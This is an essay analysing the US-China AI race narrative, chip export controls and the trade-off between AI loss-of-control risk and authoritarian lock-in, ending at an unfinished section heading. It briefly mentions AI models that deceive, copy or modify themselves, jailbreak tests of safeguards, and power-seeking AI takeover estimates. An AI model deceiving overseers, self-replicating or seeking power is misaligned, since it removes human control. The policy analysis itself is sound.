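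Some eminent researchers in China were worried about advanced AI. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that a superintelligence might see people the way people see ants.

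Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, so their collection can't show how common that view is. They also had no access to what officials say in private. They describe the Chinese scholars who talk about existential risk as an influential minority.

Some official documents raise similar concerns. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards body told AI companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The same document lists inciting the overthrow of the socialist system among the main security risks of AI-generated content. Companies must suspend any user who enters three pieces of "illegal" or "unhealthy" text in a row, or five in a day. Chinese officials can therefore fear losing control of AI and still use it to enforce one-party rule, so their fear does not remove the danger in premise 1.

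Beijing has also said it wants international rules. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk and supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. That year China also signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States and 27 other countries, acknowledging substantial risks from misuse and from problems of control. In a 2024 statement from a series of dialogues, Zhang, Yao and a group of Western scientists went further and warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". Participants in the same series had recommended in 2023 that any AI system that crossed certain red lines be shut down immediately.

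These statements are weak evidence about what China will do. Governments gain by sounding responsible, and people who fear AI often build it anyway. Dario Amodei, one of Wasil and Durgin's American examples, told the Senate in 2023 that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole, when his company, Anthropic, was already building some of the most capable models in the world. But the statements do show that there are Chinese scientists with whom Americans could discuss the problem. Some of them say that American talk of a race makes their work harder. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 complained that the first line of Trump's new AI Action Plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", made life very difficult for those in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

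### The commission's "Manhattan Project"

In its November 2024 annual report to Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its top recommendation a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously.

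Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for the evidence behind Helberg's statement and found none. The commissioners mentioned AGI only a few times, always when recommending that the United States race to build it. They did show that China wanted an AI industry able to withstand American restrictions, but a country could want that for any important technology.

Lovely also found basic mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", which has never existed, and called OpenAI a closed model when it is a company. More troublingly, they defined AGI in a single sentence both as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Only the second is close to superintelligence, so Congress could not have known what it was paying for or when the programme had succeeded.

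One reader of Lovely's article agreed that China was probably not racing but thought the technical errors were irrelevant, since someone can get a chatbot's name wrong and still be right that AGI would transform the balance of power. The reader also called the 2017 plan useless as a guide to what Chinese leaders now believed in private. Lovely, whose article had not asserted that China wasn't racing, conceded that the plan was not the best guide to China's intentions but said he had also cited newer material. He thought it significant that a commission devoted to studying China had found nothing to cite.

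Lovely has the stronger argument about the burden of proof. The commissioners were asking for a programme on the scale of a wartime effort, so they should have given Congress some evidence of the threat. If they had classified evidence that they couldn't print, they could have said so. The objection about private beliefs is still serious, because it applies to nearly everything outsiders write about China's intentions, including the reassuring claims.

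Lovely compared the commission's claim to the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. The comparison is a fair warning about how such claims spread. But what the Chinese leadership intends to do with AI will be harder to establish than the number of Soviet missiles, which spies and satellites could eventually count.

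### Who built the race story?

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the story told in Washington that whoever gets to AGI first will soon have a superintelligence that rules the world. By September 2026, the president had made a similar claim: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, has made the fullest case that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is American in origin. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts Beijing's long-term development plans with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", an essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

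He means this strong form of the story, and he doesn't deny that the two countries compete. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, he writes that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He also grants that AI might one day let the leader make its advantage permanent. He fears that Americans will act on a false belief about China until China responds and makes that belief true.

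Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that the two sides may not agree about what is at stake. Some people in each country will expect superintelligence, while others will think it a fantasy but still want their country to stay ahead in AI as an important ordinary technology. He doubts that nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed this much about what a nuclear bomb could do. This is a good argument for talking to Beijing, but it also suggests that the idea of a race to superintelligence may have mattered less than he implies, because officials who never believed in superintelligence could have supported some of the same policies for ordinary reasons.

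His earlier work gave more weight to those reasons. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race could make conflict more likely and encourage people to cut corners on safety. But they said the talk also reflected real changes, as companies competed for a small pool of talented researchers and countries such as China announced that they meant to lead the world in AI.

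*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) gives a rival account of who spread the story. It reviews the academic and policy literature and traces the story largely to government figures and policy pundits, who came to treat AI as a matter of national security because it has both civilian and military uses. On this account, officials did not need technology companies to frighten them. Some reporting supports this. In 2019 Mark Esper, Trump's defence secretary, was asking the technology industry to help the Pentagon against China's ambitions. In January 2025 Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior team "came back to China".

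Government figures and pundits in Washington are also "US-associated actors", so the evidence from He and Heeks fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the story of China racing to superintelligence is mostly American. It fits less well with the idea, which he and others have since developed, that the technology industry persuaded Washington of that story.

### How companies used it

"When the Chips Are Down" (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, traces how technology companies and their backers used the idea of a race with China in their statements and lobbying, and connects this with the policies the companies wanted. Transformer's article on the findings is not independent support for them, because one co-author edits Transformer and another wrote the article.

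Their earliest example of the AGI version is from 2017, when, according to a New Yorker report they cite, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg the following year about a scandal over Facebook users' data, he said that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors.

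The companies have since used the argument for a wide range of purposes.

| Company or group | Its argument about the race | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | More Pentagon money for AI |
| Palantir | Either America would own AI or China and Russia would | More Pentagon money for AI |
| OpenAI | American AI had to prevail over autocratic Chinese AI | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
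| American Edge Project, which Meta funds | A patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead | Fewer state AI laws |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Freedom to sell chips abroad |
| Anthropic | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first | Tighter chip controls |

OpenAI stretched the argument about a race with China in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, which mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, including one on the copyright of training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google was milder in its comments, describing a "global AI competition" in which policy would determine the outcome. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that you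 can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

The study's method can show what the companies said and what they stood to gain, but not easily whether they changed anybody's mind. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and during this period Scale AI won a $249 million contract and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. But the Pentagon also had its own reasons for wanting AI, and the companies can't all have got what they wanted, since Nvidia and Anthropic cited the same race to argue for opposite policies on chips.

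### Companies and longtermists

The AI Now Institute calls the idea of an arms race a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them support from their own government and perhaps from others. Longtermists who fear authoritarian lock-in have a different aim. They see an American lead as useful if it prevents a permanent dictatorship and leaves time to make AI safe, but worthless if it ends with humans losing control of AI.

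We can tell commercial and longtermist motives apart by looking at policies on which they conflict. A company that wants light regulation will cite China as a reason not to require safety testing, as the funders of the campaign against California's SB 1047 did. A longtermist worried about extinction has reason to accept such testing even if it delays the United States somewhat. Nvidia profits from chip exports, while longtermists who think China must not catch up have reason to oppose them. The longtermist argument has little bearing on military contracts unless the work affects who will control advanced AI.

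This test is hardest to apply to Anthropic. Babic and Wong complain that Amodei stresses safety at home while promoting the idea of an arms race abroad. Someone who fears both loss of control and Chinese lock-in could sincerely hold both positions. But chip controls would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from its support for the controls.

Funding doesn't separate the two groups either. Open Philanthropy, the foundation with longtermist concerns that helped fund CSET, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Open Philanthropy also paid for the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It funds Transformer and supports the centre where the writer of Transformer's article on the race is a resident journalist.

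Not everyone who studies existential risk favours a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh was running Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when he co-wrote his 2018 warning. The paper won an award sponsored by the Partnership on AI, an association of the world's leading AI companies, so the industry was then willing to sponsor a prize for criticism of race talk. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ó hÉigeartaigh have both taken superintelligence seriously, but reached opposite conclusions about China.

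### Self-serving arguments can be true

An argument that serves a company's interests is worth checking, but it may still be true. Zuckerberg's 2018 warning about Chinese competitors was convenient for Facebook, but within a few years TikTok had become one of its most serious rivals. Transformer accepts that some people who describe a race with China are true believers with legitimate concerns. Rendall and colleagues largely agree, but point out that groups with inside knowledge and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before.

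The critics have interests too. Chinese officials want Americans to believe their aims are peaceful. Researchers who want a treaty have a reason to hope China would sign one, and Lovely was writing a book about the race for superintelligence when he criticised the commission. So we should give most weight to evidence that doesn't depend on what anyone claims, such as where the chips are and who controls them. That evidence mostly supports the critics about what the Chinese state is doing now, but we can infer little from it about what the state would do if a Chinese company came close to AGI.

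Premise 3 is only that China *might* take the lead, and none of this refutes it. But *L*, the amount by which a tougher policy lowers the chance of lock-in, depends heavily on how likely China is to take the lead. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese lead would have a 25% chance of ending in permanent lock-in, and that a certain policy would halve China's chance of taking the lead. If that chance is 40%, the policy lowers the risk of lock-in by five percentage points. If it is 8%, because China isn't really trying, the policy lowers the risk by one point. If the policy also persuades Beijing to start racing, and so doubles the chance to 16% before halving it, the risk stays the same.

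## Do chip controls keep China behind, and at what cost?

Premise 4 of the case for a hard line is that tougher US policy makes China less likely to take the lead in AI. Chip controls are the best test of this premise, because Washington has enforced them, with many changes, since October 2022. They have left Chinese developers short of advanced chips and have probably slowed Chinese AI. The size of the slowdown is much harder to estimate, because Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones even as the gap in chips has grown.

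### How a shortage of chips slows AI

Developers train a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and using more chips generally produces a better model. In an illustration from Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A developer that can't get enough chips for the next model has to wait until someone finds a way to train it with fewer chips. Developers also need chips to run a finished model, so a shortage limits how many people can use it.

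In *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, Stephen Clare (posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as poppinfresh, 2022) summarised Gregory Allen's analysis of how the October 2022 rules produce that shortage. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips. They could try to design their own, but American suppliers could no longer sell them the specialised software. They could use older software, but their factories would lack the equipment to make advanced chips. If they tried to build that equipment, they would lack critical components.

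Chipmaking equipment matters most in the long run. In his Senate subcommittee testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called it America's most durable leverage, because people can stockpile or smuggle finished chips but would find it exceptionally hard to reproduce a full set of tools for making them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it cannot legally sell them to China.

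Chhabra, by then at Anthropic, told the senators that chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant "controllable" factor that could let China close the gap. China has plenty of the other things AI needs. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and it produces far more graduates in science and engineering. If China had enough chips, it could probably put them to use quickly.

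### The questions longtermists asked in 2022

A week after the rules came out, Clare wrote a post asking how they would affect existential risk, and he was unsure of the answer. He couldn't tell whether they would delay Chinese AI by years or decades, and he thought they might eventually produce a powerful Chinese industry that no longer needed American suppliers. He was equally unsure whether they would make war more likely. Cutting trade ties might leave each side with less to lose by starting a conflict, although he found the evidence that trade keeps the peace surprisingly mixed. If the most dangerous moment comes when one power overtakes another, delaying that moment could make war less likely. He also worried that the tension would hinder cooperation on pandemics and climate change.

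One commenter, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that the rules might reduce the number of developers and make it more likely that an American one would build AGI, though he left open whether Americans would be more careful. Fewer leading developers would mean fewer that could make a fatal mistake, and a slower China would give the leader more time for safety work. Another commenter, aogara, expected the rules to set China back by a few years but warned that the United States would lose influence. If China no longer relied on American chips, it would have less reason to accept American safety standards in order to get them.

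In aogara's view, whether the controls are worthwhile depends partly on when powerful AI arrives, and I think this is the crux. If AGI arrives in 2028, a delay of a year or two covers the critical period, and China has little time to replace American equipment. If it arrives in 2045, the delay will probably have run out, and the chip industry that the controls encouraged China to build could be one of the largest in the world.

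A third commenter, ofer, asked for evidence that the Chinese government cared less than the US government about existential risk from AI. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, has since offered some evidence about safety practices. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But that test measures how easily people can misuse a model, which is a poor guide to whether its developers could lose control of it.

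### Amodei's case and Anthropic's two scenarios

Amodei wrote his essay to rebut the claim that DeepSeek had made the controls pointless by nearly matching American models at a much lower cost. He replied that DeepSeek had matched American models seven to ten months older than its own, and that training costs had already been falling quickly. Companies spend such savings on training better models, so cheaper training does not mean they want fewer chips.

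Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China got that many chips, he argued, both countries would have such AI, and China might use its industrial base to take a commanding military lead. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time, and they might use it to build still better AI and make their lead last. He wrote that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

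Anthropic's paper from May 2026 extends this argument with two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes in the controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls, and Chinese models are a few months behind. But China puts its models to use faster in its economy and army, and sells cheap AI services to much of the world.

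The bad scenario looks a lot like the present. Anthropic estimated in the same paper that American models were at least several months ahead, so its warning is largely that this gap will persist. The introduction mentions China overtaking America, but China never has the better models in the scenario itself. The paper therefore makes a better case that a wide lead would be useful than it does for premise 4, which requires that China would take the lead without tighter controls.

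We can check whether a lead of 12 to 24 months is plausible. Amodei guesses that better methods cut the cost of training a model of a given quality to about a quarter each year. Suppose the United States has *k* times as much compute as China, and both countries learn of better methods at the same time. China can match today's best American model once the cost has fallen by a factor of *k*, which takes

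log *k* / log 4 years.

Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened the controls. At that ratio (*k* = 11), China would be about 21 months behind. If both countries also doubled their compute every year, the delay would fall to about 14 months. Both results are within Anthropic's range.

By the same formula, controls can't easily lengthen the delay much further, because doubling it would require the United States to have 121 times as much compute as China instead of 22 times. Anthropic would expect a longer delay, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods first. Theft of those methods would shorten the delay.

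### Who gains from the controls

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, whose cheaper models threaten to take customers from it and OpenAI, according to a syndicated report that NDTV carried in September 2026. It has accepted some costs for its position. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms based in China, and Chhabra told the Senate that this put national security ahead of near-term profit. This is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but a ban on selling chips to its Chinese competitors still serves its interests.

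Nvidia has an interest in opposing the controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies estimated that restrictions announced in November 2026 could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said the restrictions would not affect its total revenue because it had a backlog of orders from other customers.

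Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), a left-wing critique of Trump's AI policy, describes China hawks as true believers in a struggle between democracy and authoritarianism, and technology executives as businesspeople whose interests only sometimes match those of the hawks. This distinction fits Nvidia better than Anthropic, which has both ideological and commercial motives.

### Where the controls leak

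Smugglers have moved large quantities of chips. Federal prosecutors have accused a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (December 2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. Two days earlier, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said only that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. The $10 billion figure is therefore best treated as an allegation.

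If it is right, Amodei underestimated how much could be smuggled. He wrote in 2025 that people could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. At about $20,000 a chip, the price his figures for DeepSeek imply, $10 billion would buy half a million chips, or fewer if they were newer, more expensive ones. That is still well short of the millions he thought China would need.

Chinese companies also stocked up on chips while they could. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips in early 2025. Some were H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China. Others were H800s, which Washington allowed until October 2023, or H20s, which it still allowed. Amodei took this mix as a sign that the controls were working, since a company with free access would have bought only H100s. Chinese factories have stockpiled chipmaking equipment too, and Chhabra complained that the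 Biden administration and its allies had moved too slowly to prevent it.

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing power to a customer was not an export, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

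The Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close this loophole in November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 H100 chips, which is tiny by the standards of leading developers. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

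Enforcement will be difficult, because officials must find out who is using chips in data centres across many countries. The Bureau may also face a legal challenge. It had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked the power to act without one.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, gets around the controls without any chips crossing a border. The developer of the original model pays for most of the research and computing. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have distilled American models without permission, using thousands of fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 it accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of sending nearly 300,000 requests from Moonshot's users to Claude, Anthropic's model, and passing off the answers as its own.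 Beijing calls the American accusations groundless and accuses Washington of a double standard.

Distillation can keep a follower close to the leader but does little to help it get ahead, because a model trained on another model's outputs mostly gains abilities the other model already has. It therefore makes chip controls less effective at preserving a long US lead, but has less effect on their ability to stop China from taking the lead.

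China can also make its own chips, but its factories have struggled to make advanced ones in large numbers. They lack extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and cannot yet produce enough of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Replying to Clare's post, aogara cited a Chinese language model trained on Huawei chips as a sign that China was building alternatives. Another commenter, Wei Dai, answered that TSMC in Taiwan had manufactured those chips and could no longer do so for China.

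Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers are learning to do more with less. Phenomenal World argues that either DeepSeek succeeded without American chips, so China doesn't need them, or it got them anyway, so the controls failed. But controls can work without stopping every chip. A company that wanted 200,000 chips and got 50,000 is still held back, even if it uses them cleverly. Anthropic notes that Beijing was investing heavily in its chip industry years before 2022, so the controls can't be the only reason for that investment.

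### The gap in chips and the gap in models

The commonly quoted figures measure different things.

| What the figure compares | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's model and American models, January 2025 | 7–10 months behind | Amodei |
| Best Chinese and best American models, May 2026 | At least several months behind | Anthropic |
| Best Chinese and best US-designed chips, December 2025 | US-designed chips about four times as capable | Chhabra |
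| Total computing power of Huawei's and Nvidia's chip output | Huawei at 4% of Nvidia in 2026, 2% in 2027 | Analysis cited by Anthropic |
| Compute available to the two countries if Washington tightens controls | About 11 times more for the United States | Study cited by Anthropic |

All of these figures come from Anthropic or its staff, though some draw on other people's research, and they don't fully agree. Chhabra also said that US-designed chips outnumbered Chinese ones by about a hundred to one. If each US-designed chip is four times as capable, their combined computing power should be about 400 times that of the Chinese chips. But the 2026 figures for Huawei and Nvidia imply a ratio of 25. The estimates cover different years and companies, but the size of the difference shows that they are rough.

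Huawei's falling share also doesn't mean its output is shrinking. If Nvidia tripled its output while Huawei increased its own by half, Huawei's share would fall from 4% to 2%. Huawei's share is also not the same as China's share of compute, because Chinese companies also use chips they have imported, smuggled or rented.

The report on NDTV says China has continuously narrowed the gap in model ability despite the chip restrictions, often at a fraction of the cost. Stricter enforcement should set Chinese laboratories back if they have kept up through smuggling, renting and distillation, but it will do less if they have kept up by inventing better methods. The controls may also take years to have their full effect, since a laboratory can go on using chips it bought before a ban. Amodei expected the gap in computing power to grow with the next generation of data centres for a similar reason.

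*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays a CNBC report that tighter access to chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap between US and Chinese models through 2027. Chinese analysts told the newspaper that tighter controls could partly constrain China's access to advanced computing power, though they also expected a faster move to domestic chips. Even this partial admission is notable, because Anthropic had named Chinese officials and state media as the main voices calling the controls futile.

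Neither gap shows what the controls have achieved. China was behind in chipmaking before 2022 and might still be short of chips today without the controls, since American companies have much more money to spend on them. The controls could also be working well even though the gap in models is narrow, because without them China might already be level or ahead. Chhabra asked the senators where the United States would be without the controls, which is the right question, but he had no way to measure the answer. The best evidence comes from Chinese executives, several of whom have named the shortage of chips as a main constraint and blamed the controls for it. One said that supplying restricted American chips to China would have a "huge, really huge" effect. These executives have little obvious reason to exaggerate the controls' success, although they may hope to persuade someone to relax them.

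### The chips that Beijing turned away

Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 might have shown what China would do with more American chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the terms that took effect in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security began to judge each licence application on its merits instead of presuming it would refuse. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers.

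Few chips reached Chinese data centres. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July, even though Washington had licensed more buyers. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. But in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which cites Reuters. Even if all ten companies with American approval had received that many, the total would be a sixth of the number in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

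The Chinese government wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and American officials gave it another reason to discourage purchases from Nvidia. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The word reminds Chinese officials of the opium trade, and they responded by telling companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 chips.

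This episode weakens Nvidia's argument that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, because Beijing foresaw this dependence and refused it. It also undermines Amodei's claim that only export controls could keep China from getting enough chips. In 2026 China's own government kept out more H200s than $10 billion of smuggling would have brought in at the price his figures imply. Hawks were still right that a licence could matter more than smuggling. If Beijing had allowed the imports, Chinese companies would have received 600,000 powerful chips at once, although the H200 was by then two generations behind Nvidia's best.

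### What China can withhold

China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in precision-guided missiles, drones and other high-tech products. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them, and later that month it reached a truce with Washington that let exports continue in return for lower tariffs. According to the NDTV report, Xi's use of rare earths helped force Trump to back down from tariffs of more than 100% and blocked a rule that would have sanctioned many more Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed out that American data centres also rely on Chinese components.

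The truce on rare earths expires on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*. China has also suspended its limits on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until November 2027. When Washington announced the rule on rented chips, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Xi still welcomed Trump to Shenzhen three days after the rule came out, and the two agreed to draw up a plan for stable relations. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

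Not all of this resulted from the chip controls, since China was also responding to tariffs. But the controls are part of the same dispute, and they have led both countries to look for goods that the other cannot easily replace. The United States is expanding its mines and China is building chip factories so that they depend less on each other. A shortage of rare earths could also slow American weapons production, which would work against the policy's aim of protecting the country's military lead.

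### Are the controls an escalation?

Defenders of the controls can reply that, unlike a crash programme to build AGI, the controls slow a rival without speeding up AI in the United States. This is a good reason for a longtermist to prefer them to most other hawkish policies, but it is only partly true. Chips are scarce, and if Nvidia has enough other orders to replace its Chinese sales, as it told investors, a chip it doesn't sell to China goes to someone else, often an American developer. The January rule on H200s addressed this competition for chips by barring exports that would reduce production capacity for American customers.

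Another reply is that the controls give Washington something to bargain with. Anthropic says a large lead would help the United States win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance. Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, has said that if the United States wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to lift export controls and stop blacklisting Chinese companies.

But the United States can trade the controls for something only if it is willing to give them up. Chhabra told the Senate that the main question was how to keep China behind "for as long as possible", and a Chinese negotiator who believes that this is American policy has no reason to offer concessions. Trump is more willing to trade. He has suggested that Nvidia could sell China its newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Still, the published terms of the H200 deal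 included a payment to the US government and security checks, but no Chinese promise on AI safety. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, Rhodium Group presents bargaining with China and strictly enforcing the controls as alternative paths for Washington, and expects it to end up somewhere in between.

### Should an agreement have come first?

Some people who fear superintelligence think Washington should have sought an agreement with Beijing before cutting off its chips. Replying to Clare in 2022, Geoffrey Miller, who had taught students at a Chinese university, warned that the rules would signal that America saw itself in an AI arms race and would encourage China to invest more. The two governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024, 19 months after the rules came out. By then, Chinese officials had reason to suspect that any safety rules the Americans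 proposed were another way to hold China back. Jiang says mutual trust has to come before dialogue on sensitive technical questions.

If the controls succeed, they could also make an agreement harder to reach. China is unlikely to sign a treaty that keeps it permanently in second place, and American politicians will be less willing to accept equal limits if they have a large lead to give up. The first treaty to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But the two countries had already agreed to ban most kinds of nuclear test in 1963, when the United States was well ahead, so parity isn't essential.

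Defenders of the controls can reply that there was little to negotiate in October 2022. ChatGPT had not yet come out, and neither government would probably have taken a treaty on superintelligence seriously. Talks could have gone on for years while Chinese companies bought the best American chips. Chhabra's complaint about stockpiling suggests that such a delay would have weakened the controls, since Chinese factories bought more equipment while Washington was persuading its allies.

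Washington could have restricted chipmaking equipment first and offered talks before restricting the chips themselves. This would have preserved its most durable advantage and given Beijing a reason to negotiate, though Chinese companies would surely have bought as many chips as they could in the meantime. Whether it would have been worse to ban chips too early or too late depends on which effects can be undone. The United States can lift a ban at any time, but it can't take back chips it has already sold or make China close factories built because of the ban.

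## Does trying to win the race lower the total risk?

Premise 5 of the case for a hard line is that tougher US policy does not raise other existential risks by more than it lowers the risk of authoritarian lock-in. The premise is least likely to hold for an outright race, in which Washington puts being first to AGI or superintelligence ahead of almost everything else. Winning might prevent a permanent dictatorship, but a race would leave less time to make AI safe and could start a war.

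A short formula lets us compare these dangers. Let *m* be the chance that people lose control of AI, and assume that this would be as bad as extinction. Let *q* be the chance of authoritarian lock-in if they keep control. As before, *h* is how bad lock-in is compared with extinction, which is the same as the share of the future's value that it would destroy. The expected loss, as a share of that value, is

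*m* + (1 − *m*) × *q* × *h*.

The (1 − *m*) is there because a dictator can use AI to make his rule permanent only if people still control it.

Suppose the United States can either race or show restraint, with these invented numbers.

| | Restraint | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control (*m*) | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of lock-in if people keep control (*q*) | 30% | 10% |
| Expected loss if lock-in is as bad as extinction (*h* = 1) | 37% | 23.5% |
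| Expected loss if lock-in is a tenth as bad (*h* = 0.1) | 12.7% | 15.9% |

Racing raises the chance of losing control by five percentage points but cuts the overall chance of lock-in from 27% to 8.5%. It is much better than not racing if lock-in is as bad as extinction, but worse if lock-in is a tenth as bad. The two policies are equally good when *h* is about 0.27. So two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about how much of what is worth having would be lost under a permanent dictatorship.

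The earlier illustration of a mostly prosperous future under Chinese leadership gave an *h* of 0.37. If we compare that future with an American-led one that might itself end in tyranny, *h* falls to about 0.3. Both figures are only a little above the break-even point, so a small change in the other numbers could reverse the answer. If racing raised the chance of losing control to 25% instead of 15%, racing would be justified only if *h* were above 0.77.

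Nobody knows *m* to within five or ten percentage points. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40% gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That figure is high, but it doesn't measure the chance of an AI takeover, because a system could seek power and fail to get it.

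### Is a 5% chance of failure enough to reject racing?

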